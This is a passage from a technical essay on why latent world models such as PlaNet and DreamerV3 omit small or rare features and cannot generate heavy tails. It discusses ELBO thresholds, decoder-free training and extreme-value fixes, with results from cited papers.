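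The crash is a single event with a fixed probability, so the theorem does not make the gap in expected log score between the true value and 1 in 1,000,000 vanish. That gap is 0.00036 nats, which is hard to detect in practice. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that average scores can vary so much from sample to sample that realistic sample sizes do not suffice to compare two forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which trains and ranks models by proper scores, acknowledges that small differences in expected score need not imply similar tails and that rare events can require large samples. If two models differ only in the crash's probability, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.046 nats per decision, more than a hundred times its mean. A test needs about 65,000 independent decisions for the average difference to reach two standard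 errors, and the result then depends on six or seven crashes.

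## How the reconstruction and KL terms leave out small or rare features

The calculations so far weighted an event by how often it occurs. The ELBO also weights it by how many pixels it changes, through the reconstruction term, and by how unexpected it is, through the KL term. With a decoder like PlaNet's, the model with the best possible ELBO may have no latent for a rare event, even with unlimited training data.

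### Vanishing objects

A Gaussian decoder with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value gives an image the log-probability

$$\ln p(o \mid s) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\hat{o}$ is the decoder's prediction and $i$ runs over all colour values. An object of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in one of PlaNet's images, or 0.4%. If the decoder gets its colour wrong by 0.3 in all three channels, the log-probability falls by 48 × 0.09 / 2 = 2.2 nats at $\sigma = 1$. An error of 0.019 in every other colour value, which is less than one of PlaNet's rounding steps, would lower it by the same amount.

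Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, gave the consequence its name, object vanishing. They found that the first Dreamer agent often failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions, which suggests that the latent did not contain them. Their explanation is that errors on small objects are insignificant next to errors on the textures that fill most of the image, so the encoder receives only a weak signal to pick the objects out. To test this they built Dreaming, a version of Dreamer without a decoder, and compared the two on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000:

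| Task | Dreamer (reconstructs images) | Dreaming (no decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher-easy | 947 | 905 |
| Reacher-hard | 8 | 868 |
| Finger-turn-easy | 689 | 661 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 264 | 752 |
| Cup-catch | 698 | 925 |
| Walker-walk | 955 | 469 |
| Cheetah-run | 781 | 566 |

Comparing the easy and hard versions of a task is most informative, because the hard version has a smaller target. Dreamer did about as well as Dreaming when the target was large and far worse when it was small. Scores vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation on Finger-turn-hard exceeds 300 for both agents), but the gap on Reacher-hard is too big for this variation to explain. Dreaming did worse than Dreamer on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, as discussed below.

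A model can also leave out large objects if the rest of the image is hard to reconstruct. *MuDreamer* replaced the plain backgrounds of the same suite with unrelated videos of cars driving. With these videos, DreamerV3's mean score over 20 tasks was 83.6, compared with 739.6 with plain backgrounds and 47.9 for random actions. On Cup Catch it scored 27.9, slightly below random actions. Its reconstructions showed the background in some detail but left out the agent's own body.

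These results are partly out of date. DreamerV3 scores 499 on the ordinary Reacher-hard, though after twice as many training steps as the first Dreamer had in Okada and Taniguchi's test. But the problem returned with smaller objects in *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, DMC-Subtle, shrinks the ball in Cup Catch to a twelfth of its size, the pole in Cartpole to a twentieth of its width and the target in Reacher to a third of its size. DreamerV3 scored well below an agent trained without a decoder on these tasks.

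### The price of an unpredicted event

The KL term penalizes putting anything in the latent that the prior did not predict. Suppose a distant brake light comes on with probability $p$, given everything the model has seen so far, and changes a 4-by-4-pixel patch. The encoder can mark this event by placing the latent in a region it otherwise avoids. The best prior then gives that region probability $p$. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior is at least $\ln(1/p)$, whatever its shape inside the region, because grouping the latents into "inside" and "outside" cannot increase a KL divergence. On images without the brake light, the posterior must stay outside the region, which adds $-\ln(1-p)$, or about $p$ nats.

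Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in the reconstruction term when the latent marks the event. Marking it changes the average ELBO by

$$p\,\big(\Delta - \ln\tfrac{1}{p}\big) + (1-p)\ln(1-p) \;\approx\; p\,\big(\Delta - \ln\tfrac{1}{p} - 1\big).$$

An encoder that always marks the event with certainty therefore improves the ELBO only if $\Delta$ exceeds about $\ln(1/p) + 1$.

An encoder that can be less definite does slightly better. If it matches the exact posterior, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood, which is easy to work out for two versions of an image that differ only in the patch. Let the model give weight $w$ to the version with the brake light and $1-w$ to the version without it. Compared with $w = 0$, the expected log-likelihood changes by

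$$(1-p)\ln\!\big(1 - w + w e^{-\Delta}\big) + p \ln\!\big(1 - w + w e^{\Delta}\big).$$

For small $w$ this expression is positive only if $p\,e^{\Delta} > 1-p$, or equivalently $\Delta > \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. It is concave in $w$, so if a small $w$ does not help, no larger $w$ helps either.

The latent should therefore mark an unpredicted event only if doing so improves the reconstruction by more than about $\ln(1/p)$ nats. For $p$ = 1/10,000, the threshold is 9.2 nats. Encoding the patch improves the reconstruction by only 2.2 nats at $\sigma = 1$, so maximizing the ELBO leaves the patch out of the latent, even with more data.

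The previous section's result, that log-likelihood always favours the true probability in the end, holds only if the model can represent the true distribution. A decoder with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 can't, however large the network, because it adds so much noise to every colour value that an image with a discoloured patch already counts as an unremarkable noisy version of the ordinary one. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the same patch is worth 216 nats, and the ELBO is highest when the model keeps it.

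Whether an event clears the threshold depends on both its size and its contrast. At $\sigma = 1$ and with colour differences of 0.3, an event of probability 1 in 10,000 has to change about 68 pixels, slightly more than an 8 by 8 patch. A 4 by 4 patch that turns from black to white contributes 24 nats, which is enough. A crash that changes a quarter of the image by 0.3 contributes 138 nats, far more than it needs. The rule therefore removes the small early signs from which a model could have predicted the crash, but seldom the crash itself.

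Suppose that a brake light comes on in 1 decision in 100, and that a crash follows 1 time in 100 when it does and never otherwise. Encoding the light adds about 4.6 nats to the KL term each time it comes on. It also reduces the loss on predicting a crash by about 4.6 nats, but a crash follows only 1 brake light in 100, so the average saving is about 0.05 nats. Reconstructing the patch more accurately saves another 2.2 nats. The total saving of about 2.25 nats is well below the 4.6 nats added, so the model that best optimizes the objective leaves out the light, even though it raises the probability of a crash a hundredfold.

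### What raises and lowers the threshold

If the decoder learns a single $\sigma$ for all colour values, maximum likelihood sets $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. For a model that reconstructs ordinary images to within about 0.05, $\sigma$ is about 0.05, and omitting the patch adds 864 nats to the reconstruction loss. If an unpredictable background raises the typical error to 0.3, omitting the patch adds only 24 nats. A decoder that learns a separate $\sigma$ for each pixel can also raise it wherever small objects often come and go, which reduces the penalty for missing any one of them. Learned variance needs a minimum value because the likelihood has no upper limit where a decoder can reproduce a pixel exactly.

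If the KL term has weight $\beta$, the threshold becomes about $\beta \ln(1/p)$. The trade-off between reconstruction and KL depends only on the product $\beta\sigma^2$, so $\sigma = 0.1$ with $\beta = 1$ gives the same trade-off as $\sigma = 1$ with $\beta = 0.01$.

*KL balancing* is the name for DreamerV3's separate weights on the two copies of the KL term. The copy that trains the posterior has weight 0.1, so the encoder's penalty for an event of probability 1 in 10,000 is roughly $0.1 \times 9.2 = 0.9$ nats, which is low enough for the brake light to be encoded. The estimate is rough, because the two copies train different networks and do not add up to a single objective with a single optimum. Still, it suggests that DreamerV3 can keep small rare features that PlaNet's loss would discard. Hafner and colleagues were addressing a related problem. Complex three-dimensional scenes need a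 strong regulariser to remove irrelevant detail, while games in which single pixels matter need a weak one, and earlier world models required separate tuning for each. They report that a small weight combined with the 1-nat floor works for both.

That floor is usually called *free bits*. It removes the KL penalty on at most the first nat, which is enough to encode an event with probability above $1/e$, or 37%. For an event with probability 1 in 10,000, it reduces the penalty from 9.2 to 8.2 nats before weighting, and only if nothing else in the image has already used the free nat. PlaNet's allowance of 3 nats reduces it to 6.2 at best. Free bits therefore protect common features much more than rare ones.

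*Uniform mixing.* DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each of its categorical latents to prevent spikes in the KL term. If a latent has 32 classes, every class has a prior probability of at least 1 in 3,200, so marking an event with one class adds at most about 8 nats to the KL term. This minimum can also make the model overestimate the probability of rare events. If the model marks the crash with one class of one latent, it has to give the crash a probability of at least 1 in 3,200, about three times the true probability of 1 in 10,000. It can represent the true probability only through a combination of latents.

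The $p$ in the rule is the probability given the past, so marking an event takes few nats when the past makes it likely. If the model already encodes that the car ahead is closing on a queue of traffic, the brake light may have a probability of one half, and marking it takes only 0.7 nats.

The encoder has to introduce a lasting object only once, because the memory can then predict that it is still there. The reconstruction gain, however, recurs with every image. If the brake light stays on for five images, the total gain rises to 10.8 nats, which is above the threshold even at $\sigma = 1$.

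In the Reacher tasks, the target stays in place for the whole episode, so the model needs to encode its position only once, which takes at most $\ln 4096 = 8.3$ nats for 4,096 possible positions. Even if the target covers only 3 by 3 pixels, drawing it correctly in a training sequence of 50 images improves the reconstruction term by about 61 nats. A model that maximizes the ELBO would therefore keep the target. Its disappearance in the first Dreamer must have come from limited capacity or from gradients too weak for the model to learn it, which fits Okada and Taniguchi's account. Object vanishing in these tasks is evidence for weak training signals, but it doesn't directly test the $\ln(1/p)$ rule, which concerns brief, unexpected events.

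Reward prediction also pushes the encoder to mark crashes in the latent. DreamerV3 predicts a reward as a set of probabilities over bins. Without a mark, the best its reward predictor can do is assign probability $p$ to the crash's bin, so each crash adds $\ln(1/p)$ to the loss. A mark removes that loss but adds the same amount to the KL term. The two cancel at full KL weight, so if the crash also visibly changes the image, marking it lowers the total loss. Reward prediction cannot help when the data contain no rewards, as in most recorded driving video, or when researchers deliberately block its effect. In the pretraining stage of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, for instance, task rewards train a separate predictor and cannot shape the world model.

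### Posterior collapse and the shared encoder

If the KL penalty exceeds the reconstruction gain for every feature, the posterior becomes equal to the prior for all images. The KL term is then zero and the latent contains no information about the image. This is called posterior collapse. It would be especially damaging in an RSSM, because images reach the memory only through the latent, so a fully collapsed model would have no information about them. Hafner and colleagues added free bits to DreamerV3 to avoid solutions in which the dynamics are trivial to predict but contain too little information about the inputs. Leaving out a rare feature is collapse on a small scale. The latent stays informative in general, and only the posterior for images with the rare feature is the same as it would be without the feature. The average KL term, which engineers watch for signs of collapse, barely changes.

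The encoder can also miss events that would pass the threshold. With amortised inference, a single network produces the posteriors for all images, and training adjusts its weights to make the bound tight on average. A gap of 20 nats between the bound and the log-likelihood on crash images lowers the average ELBO by only 0.002 nats per decision. Engineers can check for such a gap by optimising a separate posterior for one unusual image and seeing how far the bound rises.

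A poor posterior on crash images also makes the prior inaccurate. Suppose the encoder encodes one crash in a hundred as a crash and places the other 99 among the latents for ordinary scenes. The KL term trains the prior to match the encoder's posteriors, so the prior learns the frequency of crashes encoded as crashes, which is 1 in 1,000,000. The KL term is then at its minimum, even though the model underestimates the probability of a crash by a factor of 100.

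### Training without a decoder

The most direct response to vanishing objects is to remove the reconstruction term. Dreaming replaces it with a contrastive objective, in which a discriminator has to pick out the image that matches each latent from the others in the batch. Okada and Taniguchi derive this objective from the ELBO by replacing the likelihood term with a bound on the information that the latent carries about the image. A small target can be as useful as a large background for telling images apart.

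Removing the decoder alone was not enough, however. With a plain contrastive loss, Dreamer scored only 115 on Reacher-hard, up from 8 with a decoder. Dreaming reached 868 only when it also predicted latents up to three steps ahead with a linear model and trained on randomly cropped images. Without the crops, its score fell to 11.

The contrastive loss can also leave out features. On Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, the camera follows the robot, so only the movement of the floor pattern shows how fast the robot is moving. Okada and Taniguchi suggest that the robot's posture alone is enough to tell the images apart, so retaining the floor would not reduce the loss. The checkered floor vanished from Dreaming's predictions for Cheetah-run.

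MuDreamer trains the latent to predict the reward, the end of the episode, the value (the expected sum of future rewards) and the agent's last action, without a decoder or a contrast between images. With videos in the background, its mean score was 517.0, against DreamerV3's 83.6, and it scored 904.5 on Cup Catch. With plain backgrounds, a weight of 0.05 on the copy of the KL term that trains the posterior gave the best mean score, 784.7. A weight of 0.2 lowered it to 603.9, and the floor and the agent's shadow sometimes turned into flat patches of colour, much as the threshold rule would predict. With a weight of zero, the losses became unstable. MuDreamer also needed batch normalisation because, without a decoder, the encoder's features could converge to a constant on some tasks.

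MuDreamer still failed on Reacher Hard, which has a small target, when the background was a video. It scored 13.5, hardly above the 7.4 of random actions, compared with 733.0 on a plain background. No other agent in the comparison did better with video backgrounds.

R2-Dreamer, the agent that Morihira and colleagues tested on DMC-Subtle, keeps DreamerV3's KL and reward terms and replaces reconstruction with a loss on correlations. A linear layer maps the latent state to a vector $k$, which should match the encoder's summary $e$ of the image. The loss is

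$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation across the batch between component $i$ of $k$ and component $j$ of $e$. The left-hand sum rewards agreement, and the right-hand sum discourages components from repeating each other, which prevents collapse. R2-Dreamer did clearly better than DreamerV3 and the other agents on the five DMC-Subtle tasks, while its average on 20 standard tasks was about the same as theirs. It also trained 1.59 times as fast as a matching DreamerV3. Random shifts of the image, which many decoder-free methods require, made it significantly worse on DMC-Subtle. That is the opposite of what Okada and Taniguchi found for their crops, and a plausible reason is that moving an image by a few pixels matters more when the object is only a few pixels wide. Morihira and colleagues leave moving backgrounds to future work.

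All of these experiments test small objects rather than rare ones. The correlation loss divides each component by its own standard deviation, so in a batch that contains one crash, a component that responds only to crashes counts as much as one that responds to half of all images. R2-Dreamer's batches hold 1,024 images, so a crash with probability 1 in 10,000 would appear in about one batch in ten. This gives a much stronger signal than weighting the crash by its probability. But the target of the loss is the encoder's own summary, so if the encoder ignores the crash, the latent state can match that summary without representing the crash. It would be worth testing whether rewards are enough to prevent this.

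Reconstruction also has advantages that these tasks may not reveal. Hauri and Zenke (2026) note in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier decoder-free agents did worse than reconstruction-based ones on Crafter, a survival game with many kinds of objects. Their own agent, which predicts continuous embeddings as a JEPA does, only matches Dreamer there.

### Reconstructing chosen parts of the image

Another approach keeps the decoder but changes its target image. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, blank out everything in the target except the parts that matter for the task, such as the robot and the object it should move. The encoder still receives the full image, so the agent needs no masks after training.

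Kim and colleagues used the same kind of driving videos as backgrounds. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks, while an agent trained with exact masks from the simulator performed about as well as DreamerV3 does without distractions. Masks from a segmentation model given a single labelled example were nearly as good on most tasks. Such masks sometimes miss part of the robot, and a decoder trained on them learns to leave that part out too. Kim and colleagues trained a second decoder to predict the mask, and left out of the loss any pixels that this decoder marked as relevant but the segmentation model did not. This raised the score on Walker Run from 557 to 730.

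The method depends on someone knowing in advance what matters. On Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues at first included only the robot's body, and performance suffered until they added the ground that it pushes against. On Reacher Easy, one labelled example was too few for the segmentation model to find the small objects. They also point out that nobody can list every relevant obstacle in driving. This is a serious limitation for rare events. If a mattress falls off a lorry and nobody has listed mattresses, the target image is blank where the mattress lies, and the loss trains the model to omit it.

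A gentler option is to keep the whole image and multiply the loss by $W$ inside boxes that mark objects. *TOGBench* (2026) does this for a diffusion model that generates aerial photographs with tiny objects. If boxes cover a fraction $f$ of the image, their share of the loss is $Wf/(Wf + 1 - f)$. For a 4 by 4 patch in one of PlaNet's images, $W = 10$ raises the share from 0.4% to 3.8%. In an ELBO at $\sigma = 1$, $W = 5$ would be enough to raise the brake light from 2.2 to 10.8 nats, past the threshold for an event of 1 in 10,000. Unmarked objects stay in the target and lose only a little weight.

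### Tokenizers in current models

In most of the large world models of 2025 and 2026, the separately trained tokenizer or autoencoder determines which details are kept. The size of the code limits what Dreamer 4's tokenizer can keep. The tokenizer has no KL term, so there is no $\ln(1/p)$ penalty for rare content. *CausalDreamer* (2026), which builds on a 350-million-parameter model with the Dreamer 4 recipe, describes a tokenizer that turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 tokens of 64 numbers each, or about one number for every 37 colour values.

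How that space is divided still depends on a reconstruction loss. Dreamer 4's loss includes a perceptual term, which Hafner and colleagues weight at 0.2, that compares images by the features an image-recognition network extracts. This term should penalise a missing object more than squared error does if the network responds to such objects, but it too is an average over the image. Training also masks a random share of each image's patches, from none to 90%. An object that fits in one patch is hidden from the encoder in 45% of training images, while an object spread over four patches is entirely hidden in only 13%, so small objects again provide less training signal.

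Other developers add loss terms that favour detail. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) trains its tokenizer with extra losses on edges, high frequencies and fine texture, and, later in training, on moving regions. *RepWAM* (2026) pulls the latents towards the features of a frozen vision model, which could preserve an object that the vision model recognises, even if the object covers few pixels. Neither change weights objects by rarity, so a rare object still contributes little to the loss, which is averaged over the data.

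Developers who judge a model by its typical output still have good reason to simplify latents and accept some loss of detail. *Keep-or-Drop?* (2026), which studies compact video tokenizers, found that regularising the latents made reconstructions slightly worse but generated video much better. Without the regulariser, the distance between generated and real video (gFVD, where lower is better) rose from 101 to 161.

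Even a larger dynamics model cannot predict what the tokenizer discards. A world model can also lose objects during prediction, after the encoder has captured them. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) hid a ball from video world models that predict in latent space. When the rest of the scene stayed visible, the predictions stopped showing the ball as present within 0.8 seconds, though a fainter trace remained for longer. If a pedestrian steps behind a parked van, the predictions a planner relies on may omit her before she reappears.

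## Why Gaussian latent variables cannot generate heavy tails

So far, the model has missed rare outcomes because training penalized those misses too little. The architecture can also rule out rare outcomes that are large numbers, such as an impact force or a repair bill. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no proper score can force a model to get the limiting shape of a tail right. In a standard variational autoencoder, the choice of distributions and networks makes the tail light before training starts.

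### How far a network can stretch Gaussian noise

Many decoders use linear layers and simple activations such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the latent space into finitely many regions and applies one linear map in each. The steepest of these maps limits how much the network can stretch distances, so its output satisfies $|f(z)| \le k|z| + b$ for some constants $k$ and $b$. The output can exceed a large value $u$ only if the latent lies at least $(u-b)/k$ from the origin. Under a Gaussian, the probability of that falls roughly like $e^{-(u-b)^2/2k^2}$, so the output's tail stays Gaussian even if training makes $k$ large.

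To generate a heavy tail from a Gaussian latent variable, a network must compute a function that keeps getting steeper. Suppose an impact force follows the earlier power law, exceeding $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. To produce it from a standard Gaussian $z$, the network would need a function that grows roughly like $e^{z^2/6}$. A piecewise-linear network has finitely many pieces, so it can approximate this curve only over a limited range, beyond which its output follows a straight line. Suppose that line passes through the correct values at 21.5, which the force exceeds 1 time in 10,000, and 215, which it exceeds 1 time in 10 million. The true probability of exceeding 2,154 is 1 in 10 billion, but the network's is about 3 in $10^{89}$.

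Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023), in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, proved a version of this for the standard variational autoencoder, whose decoder adds Gaussian noise. The latent $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and the output is a single number $x = \mu(z) + \sigma(z)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian and two networks compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They showed that $x$ has a light tail if both networks are piecewise linear (Proposition 6). The same holds for each output when there are several.

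Their proof splits the latents into two groups. In one, the mean $\mu(z)$ already exceeds $u$, which requires a very unusual latent. In the other, the decoder's noise has to make up the difference, which also becomes too unlikely as $u$ grows. There is a shorter route to the same conclusion. Both networks grow at most linearly, so

$$|x| \;\le\; k|z| + b + (k'|z| + b')\,|\varepsilon|.$$

If $x$ is Gaussian, $\mathbb{E}|x|^a$ is finite for every $a > 0$. Markov's inequality gives $P(|x| > u) \le \mathbb{E}|x|^a / u^a$. Because this holds for every $a > 0$, the probability falls faster than any power of $u$.

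The argument uses only linear growth, so it also covers smooth activations such as tanh and softplus. A variance network adds the product $|z||\varepsilon|$, where $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussians. The tail of this product falls roughly like $e^{-u}$, which is heavier than a Gaussian tail but lighter than any power law.

Many implementations take the exponential of the variance network's output to keep it positive. The proposition then no longer applies, because an exponential grows faster than linearly. Every moment of $x$ is still finite, however, because the exponent grows at most linearly in $|z|$ and $e^{ak|z|}$ has a finite mean for Gaussian $z$. The tail resembles that of a log-normal variable (the exponential of a Gaussian), which some statisticians call heavy.

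The exponential makes a large difference in practice. If the output is the exponential of a straight line through the same two points as before, its probability at 2,154 is only about eight times too low.

A world model also chains many random steps, which can make tails heavier. If each latent's standard deviation grows linearly with the previous latent, 16 steps can multiply 16 Gaussian factors, and the product's tail falls roughly like $e^{-8u^{1/8}}$. This eventually falls faster than any power law, but only once $u$ is enormous. If the standard deviation grows exponentially instead, the third latent in the chain can already have infinite moments of every order. PlaNet's memory prevents both effects. It is a gated recurrent unit, whose components stay between −1 and 1. The prior's mean and standard deviation depend only on this memory, so they are bounded too, and each latent has a Gaussian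 tail however long the rollout.

### Joint extremes in a few fixed proportions

Several earlier generators feed the network heavy-tailed noise instead of Gaussian noise. Each output can then have the same tail index as the noise (the $\alpha$ in $x^{-\alpha}$), but Lafon and colleagues show that such a generator still gets combinations of extremes wrong.

They describe an observation with non-negative components by its radius, which is the sum of the components, and its direction, which is each component's share of the sum. In their Proposition 8, $n$ independent latents with the same heavy-tailed distribution pass through a ReLU network, and the directions concentrate on at most $n$ points as the radius grows.

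Suppose two independent latents, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-2}$. Each exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, but both do so with probability 1 in 100 million. An extreme draw therefore nearly always has one huge latent and one ordinary one. Suppose the network computes the front force of a crash as $2Z_1 + Z_2$ and the side force as $Z_1 + 3Z_2$. When $Z_1$ is huge, the ratio of front to side force is close to 2 to 1, and when $Z_2$ is huge, it is close to 1 to 3. Almost none of the most violent simulated crashes has equal front and side forces, although such crashes can happen in reality.

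Adding latents allows more ratios, but never a continuous range. This limit holds only if the latents are independent, because if one random factor scales them all, they can become large together in any proportion.

### Building the heavy tail in

The repairs draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and with values above high thresholds. Its main tool here is the generalised Pareto distribution. Under mild conditions, the amount by which $X$ exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately satisfies

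$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \;\approx\; \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

A positive shape parameter $\xi$ gives a power-law tail with index $1/\xi$, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative value gives a tail with a finite upper limit. The excess of the impact force over 21.5 follows this formula exactly, with $\xi = 1/3$ and scale $\sigma = 7.2$.

A modeller can estimate these two numbers from the recorded exceedances and use them to extrapolate to larger ones, but the estimates can be rough. For 250 values with a true tail index of 1.5, Lafon and colleagues estimated an index of 1.28 from the largest fifth of the values and 1.67 from the largest tenth. With each tenfold increase in size, the probability falls by a factor of about 19 under the first estimate and about 47 under the second.

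Their fix generates radius and direction with separate autoencoders. The radius model replaces the Gaussian latent with an inverse-gamma variable, which has a power-law tail, and its decoder, roughly speaking, multiplies that latent by lighter-tailed noise. The product keeps the latent's tail index, which the model can learn along with its other parameters. The direction model has Gaussian latents and takes the radius as an input in the form $1/(1+r)$, so the distribution of directions converges as the radius $r$ grows.

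On synthetic data with a tail index of 1.5, the standard autoencoder's average loss on the radius (the negative ELBO) was 1.21 on 250 training values, 4.81 on the validation set and infinite on 10,000 test values. The repaired model, which had to learn the tail index, had losses of 0.95, 1.12 and 1.15 on the same three sets. The standard model's infinite test loss fits the earlier calculation that a Gaussian tail has an infinite expected loss when the true index is 2 or less.

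Lafon and colleagues also used 50 years of daily river flows at five stations on the upper Danube. They trained on every 25th day (730 days) and tested on the other 17,486. The test measured how often several stations exceeded their own 99% quantile on the same day, which never happened in the training data. ParetoGAN, one of the earlier generators, passes Pareto noise through a network trained to produce samples that a critic cannot tell from real ones.

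| Stations above their 99% quantile together | Test data | Radius and direction | ParetoGAN | Standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.48% | 0.22% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Four | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0% |
| All five | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0% |

The repaired model is the best of the three, though it still underestimates joint floods by a factor of about two in the first two rows. ParetoGAN gives the same figure for three stations as for four. Lafon and colleagues got this result each time they repeated the experiment, and they attribute it to extremes lying along one direction. At the 90% quantile, however, ParetoGAN came closer to the test data than their model. The test is also small. All five stations exceeded the threshold on about 44 days, and since floods last for days, these probably belong to far fewer separate floods.

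*t^3-Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian prior, encoder and decoder with Student's t-distributions. A t-distribution is bell-shaped in the middle but has power-law tails, whose index is a parameter $\nu$ called the degrees of freedom. The model, t3VAE, in effect draws one random scale and multiplies both the latent and the decoder's noise by it. This shared scale makes the latents dependent, so the finite-directions result does not apply.

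They also changed the loss. Maximising the ELBO is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between two joint distributions of observation and latent, one built from the data and encoder, $q$, and one from the prior and decoder, $p$. Kim and colleagues replaced this with a power divergence,

$$D_\gamma(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\,\|q\|_{1+\gamma} - \int q \left(\frac{p}{\|p\|_{1+\gamma}}\right)^{\gamma}\right], \qquad \|p\|_{1+\gamma} = \left(\int p^{1+\gamma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\gamma}},$$

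which approaches the KL divergence as $\gamma$ goes to zero. They set $\gamma = -2/(\nu + m + n)$, where $m$ and $n$ are the dimensions of the latent and the observation. With this choice, $p^\gamma$ is proportional to one plus a sum of squares, so after an approximation the loss reduces to squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the encoder. The new loss does not bound the likelihood, so t3VAE is no longer variational in the strict sense.

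In a test of the tails, several models trained on 200,000 numbers from a two-peaked mixture of t-distributions with $\nu = 5$ each generated 500,000 numbers. The Gaussian autoencoder produced none beyond ±10, where the true distribution would put about 140. Most models passed a statistical test comparing their full samples with the data, but the Gaussian one failed when the test used only values beyond ±6. In a two-variable version, t3VAE was the only one of six models whose tails passed. Three of the five that failed also used t-distributions, but they either kept the latents independent or changed only the decoder.

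In the one-variable test, though, t3VAE did best with $\nu$ near 20, far from the true index of 5. If its decoder network grows at most linearly, its tail must eventually fall at least as fast as $x^{-20}$. Far enough out, doubling $x$ divides the true tail probability by about 32 and the model's by at least about a million. The tests therefore show that t3VAE fits well over the range of the samples, but not that its limiting tail is correct.

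Spatial extremes raise a further problem. In *Flexible and efficient emulation of spatial extremes processes via variational autoencoders*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) consider the probability that one location is extreme given that another is. In a Gaussian process, this probability goes to zero as the threshold for an extreme rises, unless the two locations are perfectly correlated. They point out that the design of Lafon and colleagues suits only cases where the probability stays above zero.

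XVAE places latents at points on the map, and each latent affects only its surroundings. An adjustable tilt controls each latent's tail, which is a power law at zero tilt and tapers off exponentially at larger tilts. Neighbouring places can then have extreme values together, while distant ones are independent.

Zhang and colleagues simulated five kinds of data at 2,000 locations and predicted the values at 100 held-out locations with XVAE and with Gaussian process regression. The Gaussian process did better on Gaussian data, and XVAE did better on the other four kinds. On monthly maxima of sea temperature at 16,703 points in the Red Sea, XVAE also closely reproduced how often high temperatures coincide. But it draws its latents independently at each time step, which Zhang and colleagues call a major drawback. A world model that did this could not predict one time step from the previous one.

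Ma, Zhang and Wikle (2025), in *Modeling Spatio-temporal Extremes via Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, let an outside variable, the El Niño index, change the tilts. This is closer to a world model, in which actions change the distribution of outcomes. On simulated data, replacing the index with noise made a score for the upper tail substantially worse. On fire-weather data from 1,118 places in eastern Australia, reversing the index changed the generated values little, and Ma and colleagues conclude that El Niño is not a dominant predictor there. They compared the model only with reduced versions of itself. The model also estimates each month's tilts partly from the following month's latents, so it cannot forecast in its current form. None of these four models generates rollouts, and how a heavy-tailed latent would behave when a model feeds its predictions back in is an open question.

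### Where the limit matters in a world model

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image has a heavy tail, and Proposition 6 does not limit a world model that predicts only images. The limit matters for quantities with no practical ceiling, such as forces, costs, trading losses and rainfall. It matters most for averages over the tail. If a cost has a tail index of 1.5, the mean of the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes (the CVaR at that fraction) is three times the threshold that those outcomes exceed. For a zero-mean Gaussian with the same threshold, it is only 1.06 times the threshold.

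The proposition does not apply to DreamerV3's categorical latents, but they cannot generate heavy tails either. One class can decode to a force of 20 and the next to a force of 20,000, but the latents have finitely many combinations and the memory is bounded as in PlaNet, so the decoder's predictions have a largest possible value. Strictly speaking, their tail is even lighter than a Gaussian's.

DreamerV3's reward predictor goes further by placing its bins at $\pm(e^{|v|} - 1)$, with $v$ evenly spaced from −20 to 20, so the outermost bins are near ±485 million. A power law is easy to represent on this scale because the probability of a larger reward falls by a roughly constant factor for each unit of $v$, about 20 for a tail index of 3. The bins therefore remove the light-tail limit over about eight orders of magnitude.

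However, they do not extrapolate. If the largest recorded loss is 1,000, training pushes the probability of every bin well beyond it towards zero, whereas a generalised Pareto tail could be used to estimate the probability of larger losses from the smaller ones. The wide range also makes the mean, which is all that the policy's training uses, sensitive to small errors in probability. An erroneous probability of one in a million on an outermost bin shifts the predicted reward by 485.

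Unlike a heavy-tailed variable, the crash with probability 1 in 10,000 has no tail shape for the model to get wrong. A model with a Gaussian latent can give the crash the right probability by producing it whenever the latent is more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. A model that gives the crash a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 has put this boundary at 4.75 standard deviations instead. Switching to a t-distribution would change where the boundary should be, but would not provide a stronger training signal for putting it there.

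Kim and colleagues mix up these two problems in their image experiments with t3VAE, where they treat a dataset with a few common classes and many rare ones as heavy-tailed. A photograph of a bald man is rare in a collection of faces, but none of its pixel values are extreme. On generated faces, t3VAE scored 50.6 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), against 64.7 for the Gaussian autoencoder and 51.8 for a Gaussian autoencoder with its KL weight cut to 0.05. Cutting the KL weight therefore gives most of the improvement without heavy tails, as one would expect if the main obstacle is the KL penalty on unusual features.

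Generated samples can help tell the two faults apart. If simulated crashes happen at about the right rate but their forces never reach the highest on record, the tail has the wrong shape, and it is sensible to model crash force with a generalised Pareto distribution. If crashes hardly ever happen in the simulation, a better model of their force will not help.

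## What the training data leave out, and attempts to add it

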